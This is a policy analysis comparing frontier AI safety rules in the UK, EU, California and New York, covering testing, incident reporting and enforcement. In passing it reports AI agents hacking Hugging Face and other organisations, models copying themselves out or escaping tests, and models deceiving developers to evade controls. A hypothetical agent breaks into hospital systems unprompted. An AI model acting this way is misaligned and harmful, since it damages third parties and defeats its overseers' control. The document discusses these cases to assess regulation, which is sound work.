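*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak. The absence of deadlines supports that view. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could establish that some companies had missed it. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, but a government that has done neither by 2028 could still claim to be working on them.

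### Whether the Manchester Compact would repeat Seoul

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on his four principles while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami, where the presidency passes to Britain.

The case for seeking international principles before a British law is strongest for the danger described in the Institute's letter. If AI begins to improve itself inside a laboratory in California or Beijing, a British law that regulates the sale of models might not apply until long afterwards. A developer that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals. The people in the industry who told Burnham that intervention was needed may therefore have wanted assurance that their rivals would slow down too, which no single country can give.

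This argument requires an agreement that binds the companies' home governments and lets each side check on the other. The four principles fall far short of that. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and credited the word to President Trump, which may help keep the Americans involved.

Critics can fairly object that these discussions started at Seoul. The signatories there agreed to manage risks, be accountable and be transparent, which closely matches the subjects of Burnham's first three principles. Governments at the same summit agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Two and a half years later, the Paris signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, which is largely the same task. Companies also signed a White House pledge in September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles in December.

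The objection is right about the subjects, but two of the principles change more than it suggests. A company could keep every Seoul commitment while saying nothing about an escaped agent and letting no outsider examine its training, which Burnham's principles on transparency and verification would not allow. But if the Compact only restates the principles, a developer could still decide which incidents to report and how much of an evaluator's evidence to redact.

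The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on a global convention, which would be more ambitious. A convention normally binds the countries that ratify it, and many would need to change their laws to comply. Burnham has not said whether the Compact would bind anyone. If it did, Britain would probably need the frontier AI law that he has put second.

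## What the EU code, California and New York require

The European Union, California and New York have each passed the kind of law that Britain has put off, but none of them requires developers to let a government test a model before release. The EU comes closest to requiring outside testing, because companies that sign its code of practice promise to bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. California and New York only require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer can comply by reporting that none were.

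### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in a few lines and does not specify how much testing is enough.

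The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code) details one way to comply with the Act, but developers may choose another, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies for breaching the Act, but it cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking the code. A signatory that ignored the code would still lose its simplest evidence that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information.

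The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final form on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the Act when they offer a model in the EU, but they do not have to use the code's methods to do so.

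This code is separate from a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover testing for severe risks. More than 180 organisations have signed the newer code, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The chapter covers the same models as the Act's systemic-risk duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. The Act sets no revenue threshold for these duties, so a start-up with one very large model has the same duties as Google. Publishing a model's weights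 does not exempt the developer.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but developers can estimate it before training and so know early whether the rules will apply. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but nobody could apply it before testing the model.

A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. The signatory must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It also estimates when a future model might go beyond the highest tier its models have reached. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before launch and give a copy within five business days of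 finishing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, as companies do under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify the decision to a regulator. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

Before launch, the signatory also writes a report on the particular model. The report describes the model, its evaluations and their results, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might therefore not see the complete case for a model's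 safety until three weeks after the public starts using it. The AI Office does not approve the report, and the company does not have to wait for a reply.

Most of this goes to the AI Office in confidence. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore learn much more than it could from a public framework, but journalists and researchers may learn less than they do under the American state laws.

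Signatories also promise to report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
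| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadline for the first report is later for a death than for a stolen model. This makes some sense because a regulator might still be able to limit the damage from a failing power grid or a recent theft, while the link between a model and a death may take longer to establish.

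### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the EU code must also have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, as part of the assessment they complete before launch.

The code is unusually specific about what evaluators need. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists access to a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. To get this access, evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

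A signatory to the EU code can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on a copy of Wikipedia. This exception is sensible for a minor update or a smaller version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, because a company would struggle to argue that its most capable model yet is no more capable than the last one in any area that matters for risk.

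The other exception applies when a signatory looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. It may still release the model if it started looking early and allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more in practice, because few organisations have the staff and security to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons, and several developers may want them in the same month. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of the search, including how much time and access the company offered evaluators.

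The EU requires a test before release but does not require a government to run it. A signatory needs an outside evaluator unless an exception applies. The developer can choose a private company or a nonprofit, and the evaluator cannot stop the launch. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, could try to satisfy the Act with internal tests alone, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that these were good enough.

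The duty has been slow to change what developers do. Independent reviews were still rare when the Future of Life Institute graded developers in July 2026, nearly a year after the Act's duties began. However, the Commission could not yet enforce those duties.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office enforces these duties, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

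Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and can fine a company just for refusing an information request. Under the Act, the Commission is expected to ask for documents first and to evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It is not required to test models, so a developer that hears nothing from the AI Office can launch without a government test.

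The Commission has too few staff to use the power on every model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The unit may hire outside experts, but its staff also have to read signatories' reports and follow up incidents. The unit will probably save full evaluations for models that worry it or for companies whose documents seem to lack detail.

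The powers might be useful in incidents like the one in July, shortly before they began, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The EU learned about the hack from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act. Gao reported that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened a complaints channel for the public, another for companies that build products on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

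Under the EU AI Act, developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, so a research model used only inside a Californian laboratory may fall outside it. This is a serious gap if, as Britain's AI Security Institute believes, some of the worst risks now arise during development.

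The Act's duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, but the EU has postponed other parts, causing some confusion about whether the rules for frontier models apply. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. National governments have also been slow to set up enforcement bodies, but this matters little for frontier models because the AI Office deals with their developers directly.

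### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 53 lets developers decide how to manage risks but requires them to explain those decisions publicly.

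It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. That total includes computing used to refine the model afterwards. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards this threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant qualifies.

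The law can miss a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train or that came from a company with low revenue. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

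A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from the company's own use of its models, among other subjects.

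Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework. Because of the duty to comply, a developer in California now risks a lawsuit from the state if it breaks its own framework, where it used to risk only embarrassment. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Together, these rules give a cautious legal department a reason to keep promises vague, which is the opposite of what the law's supporters want.

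A developer must publish a transparency report by the date it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Every report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in the system card they would probably have published anyway. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, which would now be a clear breach if the model is above the computing threshold.

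SB 53 does not require a government or any other outsider to test a model before release. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, and it could probably comply by saying that it uses none. But if its framework promises an outside test before each release, skipping one breaks the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

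The state attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. A developer is more likely to worry about the publicity or what a court case might reveal.

### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

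The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and stolen model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident. The agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. California might have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but it would also have had to show that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed bill before it, told Pho that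 excluding such cases was a mistake. He has a good point, because regulators learn most from failures that cause little harm. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

SB 53 does more about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This could warn the state about a model months before its release, or about one that the company never releases. The company writes these confidential summaries, so the state sees the conclusions without the underlying evidence. They are still an improvement on a system in which the government may get no official notice of a new model before its launch.

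The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Employees in other roles do not get this protection, though California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report lawbreaking.

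*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Those means are limited. California receives frameworks, summaries and incident reports, and can sue over a false statement, but the law gives it no right to examine a model. The state would probably discover a false claim only if an employee came forward or something went wrong. The paper recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

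### California's plans for compulsory testing

California is preparing for outside checks but does not yet require them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it did not want a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

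These laws cover who may check a developer, but a requirement that developers be checked is still only a proposal. On 18 November, Newsom's administration published recommendations for a much stricter system, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and show that they can shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

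Under the recommendations, a company could no longer meet its duties in California by describing whatever it had decided to do, but they are not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a separate bill, backed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, that would impose "speed limits" on AI development.

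### What New York's RAISE Act requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to comply. Many descriptions of it are out of date. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

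The amendments replaced most of the original text with a close copy of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires a published framework, a transparency report by the release date, and a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also the same, so the July hack would probably have fallen outside it too.

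| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
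| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| New reporting rules | Mostly need new legislation | The office can add them by regulation |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who work on these risks | No specific section |

Developers will notice New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents before the other differences. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, because it could hardly tell New York about an incident and keep it from California for another 12 days.

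Registration is also new. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with the office and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and the people who will answer official questions. The requirement is a little like a licence, except that the company does not have to show that its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size. The fees may matter more, because they pay for the regulator without annual negotiations over the state budget.

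The RAISE Act does not require an outside test before release either. Like SB 53, it requires the framework to cover the use of third parties and the transparency report to state how far they were involved. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it under the Act, so a developer can share an unreleased model with an evaluator without first publishing its transparency report.

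The office has a broad power to ask for more information, so it could require developers to send it their frameworks directly or explain what they learned from an incident. It probably could not use this power to order a test, because the Act describes the power as covering reporting and publication. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul had raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a requirement would probably need another change in the law.

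New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These violations include failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty section mentions only large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident might therefore break the law without being fined under it.

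New York was still setting up its enforcement late in 2026. In September Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the office in the Department of Financial Services. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the Act, and the Department of Financial Services office had by then opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That office's first annual report, which will include anonymous information about incidents, is not due until 2028.

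### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Agencies can sue or pressure a state, but only Congress or the courts can remove the duties its law imposes.

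Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September Senate negotiators offered a different draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

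The Senate draft shows that Congress could override state laws without weakening the rules. A power to block a dangerous model would do more than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The risk for the states is that Congress removes their laws first and leaves the federal replacement weak or unfunded. Companies can fairly complain that each new state law can bring its own deadlines and forms. Illinois has already joined California and New York with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

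Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force. The three main frontier AI bills then before Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers therefore had no good reason to expect a federal law to free them from New York's January deadline.

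If the federal government adopts incident reporting requirements at least as strict as New York's, the office can let developers follow those instead. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they file it federally.

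## One model followed through the UK, EU, California and New York rules

In the table below, "required" means a law imposes the duty, "promised" means companies have agreed to it, and "encouraged" means a government or a voluntary text recommends it. The EU column assumes the developer has signed the EU code.

| | United Kingdom | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
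| Safety framework | Promised at Seoul | Promised in the code | Required | Required |
| Risk thresholds | Promised; the company sets them | Promised; the company sets them and justifies them to a regulator | Required; the company sets them | Required; the company sets them |
| Outside testing before release | Promised loosely, with no right of access for the AI Security Institute | Promised, with two exceptions | Absent, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Absent, with the same duty to disclose |
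| Report at release | Promised in general terms, with no deadline | Promised, mostly in confidence | Required, in public | Required, in public |
| Incident reporting | Encouraged | Required by the AI Act, with deadlines in the code | Required for a narrow class of incidents | Required for the same class, sooner |
| Internal use | Promised in part, by companies that signed the Paris Call | Promised, though the Act's reach is disputed | Required: regular summaries to the state | Required: regular summaries to the state |
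| Whistleblowers | Absent, apart from general employment law | Required by separate EU law; the code encourages more | Required for staff who manage these risks | Absent from the Act |
| Power to stop a release | Absent | Present: the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Absent | Absent |

These labels leave out who receives the information and when. Following one model through all four systems fills that in.

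Suppose a large American developer launches a new closed model on 1 June 2027 and sells it worldwide. The model exceeds every computing threshold. The company exceeds every revenue threshold and has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code. The laws are unchanged since December 2026, except that New York's has taken effect, and Britain still has no frontier AI law.

### Internal use from February

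In February the company's engineers start using the model to write code and help design its successor. The European Commission should already know about the model, because the developer had to notify it when training passed the Act's computing threshold. Britain does not require developers to give an equivalent notice.

Under the EU code, the developer may use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts the developer's own use of a model as use, so this rule applies in February as well as at launch. The developer also promises to run quick tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It does not have to send the AI Office a report on the model yet. The Office gets some warning from the report on the company's previous flagship, which the company normally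 updates every six months. It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how more advanced models may differ.

It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers a model at this stage. The Act requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", according to the passage quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). That wording favours a broad reading, but the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the market, and this model is not on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

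California and New York each receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's law allows state officials to send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government and to state bodies. That permission does not mention the internal-use summaries or any foreign government.

New York's law is looser. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new AI office send both the summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act does not define that phrase, so Britain could ask for the documents, but the office might read it as covering only American bodies.

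Otherwise, the UK government learns about the internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it. A worried employee in San Francisco has little reason to contact the AI Security Institute, because SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to British officials.

### The month before launch

In May the developer needs an outside evaluator to meet its promise under the EU code. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, so the evaluator would have to start by about 4 May to finish before launch. Twenty business days is generous by current standards, since the AI Security Institute often has only a few days.

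The AI Office does not get the results yet. The developer must settle its framework by 18 May, two weeks before launch, but an established company will probably already have one and only need to send any changes. California and New York do not require notice of a launch.

Britain could learn more in this month than in any other. If the developer gives the Institute a version of the model without safeguards, British officials may know more about its ability to attack networks than any regulator in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. Otherwise, they may not even know the launch date. The company decides whether to share that version, though the events of September 2026 showed that the White House also has some say.

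### Launch day

On 1 June the developer publishes one transparency report for both California and New York, because their laws mandate identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anyone in Britain can read it the same day, although no British law requires such a report. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must normally say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

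The AI Office receives a much fuller report, which covers:

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgement wrong
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision

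Because of the last item, the EU could learn that British or American officials had influenced a release even if the British public had heard nothing about it. The developer cannot shorten this report to protect its commercial interests. It may remove only what national security laws require it to remove, which gives the American government some control over what the EU sees.

Britain has no right to any of this, but the developer has already written the report and could send the Institute a copy the same day.

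### A serious incident two weeks later

On 15 June the developer learns that an agent running on its model has broken into the computers of two hospitals, one in Dublin and one in Leeds, without being told to. The table gives the deadline for the developer's first report, depending on how bad the consequences are.

| Consequence | EU AI Office | California | New York | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
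| The hospitals cancel appointments, but nobody is hurt | 20 June | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| The attack injures a patient | 20 June | 30 June | 18 June | No duty |
| Patients are in imminent danger | 20 June | 16 June, to an appropriate authority | 16 June, to an appropriate authority | Possibly 16 June, through the American laws |

In the mildest case, only the EU would receive a report, because the code covers serious cyber security breaches even if no one is hurt. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would have to report it by 17 June. The state laws would probably not apply, just as SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July hack, so neither would New York's shorter deadline.

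Even the EU report would be uncertain if the agent had attacked only the hospital in Leeds. The code does not limit reports to incidents inside the EU, but the Act addresses risks "at Union level", and the company's lawyers could argue that a purely British incident does not count.

The imminent-danger rule is the most interesting for Britain because it is the only duty in the three systems that might lead a developer to warn a British authority directly. Neither state's law requires the authority to be American, and for patients in Leeds the sensible choice would be a British one. However, the phrase "as required by law" leaves room for doubt.

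In the other cases, Britain would probably hear only from the hospital, which might not know which model was involved in the attack or that a hospital in Dublin had the same problem. The developer's first report to the AI Office would cover the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the developer thinks the authorities should do. British defenders would need that information just as urgently, but would get it only if the developer or the AI Office shared it.

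The AI Office may not have full information either. If it allowed the developer extra time after the launch, the full report on the model is not due until 22 June, two days after the incident report, and officials would have only a shorter interim version until then. They could still order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Nobody in London, Sacramento or Albany could give such an order.

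### If the model were Chinese and open-weight

Suppose instead that a Chinese company, which has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, publishes the weights of an equally capable model on 1 June. If the company offers the model in the EU, the AI Act applies, and the company should have notified the Commission and tested the model. It has not promised to use outside evaluators. The Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

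The state laws might not apply, because the company may have trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations. If they did apply, the attorneys general could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in America.

The Institute would know nothing about the model before launch, but on 1 June it could download the model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it liked. Britain might therefore learn more about this model's capabilities than about those of an American model that its developer withheld, but criminals could learn the same things just as early.

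Incident reporting would work badly everywhere. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident or of its model's involvement, and a company that has published its weights cannot see what people do with them on their own computers.

The release would also relax a rule for other developers. The EU code lifts its security commitments for any model less capable than one people can already download. This makes sense because thieves gain little by stealing a weaker model, but one Chinese release could end those commitments for several Western models.

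### If the developer were small and British

Suppose a British start-up with 40 staff trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Britain and the EU. This is above the EU's computing threshold but below those of California and New York, which would require nothing. If the start-up later passed 10^26 operations while its revenue was still low, both states would require a basic transparency report and reports of any incidents, but not a framework.

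The EU would treat the start-up much like a large developer unless it could show that its model did not pose systemic risk. Under the code, the start-up could write a less detailed report, make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. It would still have to tell the EU about its model, its tests and its serious incidents, although the UK would not require it to report any of this.

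The experts who led the drafting of the chapter intended it to apply more narrowly. In an accompanying statement, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could be above the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest.

The start-up could give the Institute access more easily than an American company could, because the Institute is part of its own government. It might also welcome free testing by experts it could not afford to hire. The Institute might be less keen, since testing a model behind the frontier would take time away from testing more dangerous ones.

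### Whether Britain benefits from other countries' laws

British ministers could argue, with some force, that Britain gets most of the benefits of these laws without passing one. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports online and have no reason to write a separate version for Britain. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, but British readers can see it too. Similarly, if a developer strengthens a filter because the AI Office questioned it, British users will probably get the stronger filter, since maintaining a weaker one for Britain would be extra work.

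California can sue a developer over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which makes the published reports more trustworthy for readers everywhere, including in Britain.

The laws only partly explain why these documents exist, because twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, before the EU code was final and before California had passed SB 53. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that publishing them was already an industry practice among the major developers, but considered that some were not reporting enough. The laws' main effect is that a large developer now risks a penalty if it stops publishing. This is valuable to Britain, which has no other way to prevent developers from stopping.

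Published frameworks can also be weak. SaferAI gave the frameworks low scores in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether the law has improved the frameworks. Improvement may be slow. *Global AI Governance Overview* argues that the EU code requires measurable risk tiers but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into a working system.

Martino Lena (2026) raises a related objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office can at least ask a developer to explain such a choice and demand the documents behind it, while a British official has to guess the developer's reasons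 from the published summary.

The argument fails for everything that developers send only to officials. They send the full report on a model to the EU, and the internal-use summaries to California and New York, which both exempt them from public records laws. California will publish incident information each year from January 2027, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, too late and too vague to help a hospital keep an agent out of its network.

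A private document can also differ from the public one, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did, so a government that relies on published documents may overestimate the company's confidence.

Britain also does not control the laws it benefits from. Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so an American agency could in principle weaken it through the terms of a purchase. Each law is also tied to its own market. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, counts as deployed under SB 53 and needs a transparency report, but its developer may not owe the EU any report on it.

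The British public therefore gets nearly all the information the American public gets, but the British government gets much less than the authorities in the EU, California and New York. Ministers could narrow that gap without a statute by asking every developer to send the Institute the reports it already sends to those authorities. Developers would have almost nothing extra to write. Some might refuse because of reasonable worries about leaks or because they need American approval, but ministers would then know who had refused and why.

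### Whether Britain has testers the others lack

Defenders of the British approach can reply that direct testing matters more than reports, and that the Institute's staff test models themselves. This is an advantage over California and New York, whose officials have no right under these laws to examine a model.

The comparison with the EU is closer, because the Commission has a legal power to evaluate models, which the Institute lacks, but far fewer people to do it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited the Institute as an example of how to recruit, with higher pay, faster hiring and staff who seek out candidates in person, and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

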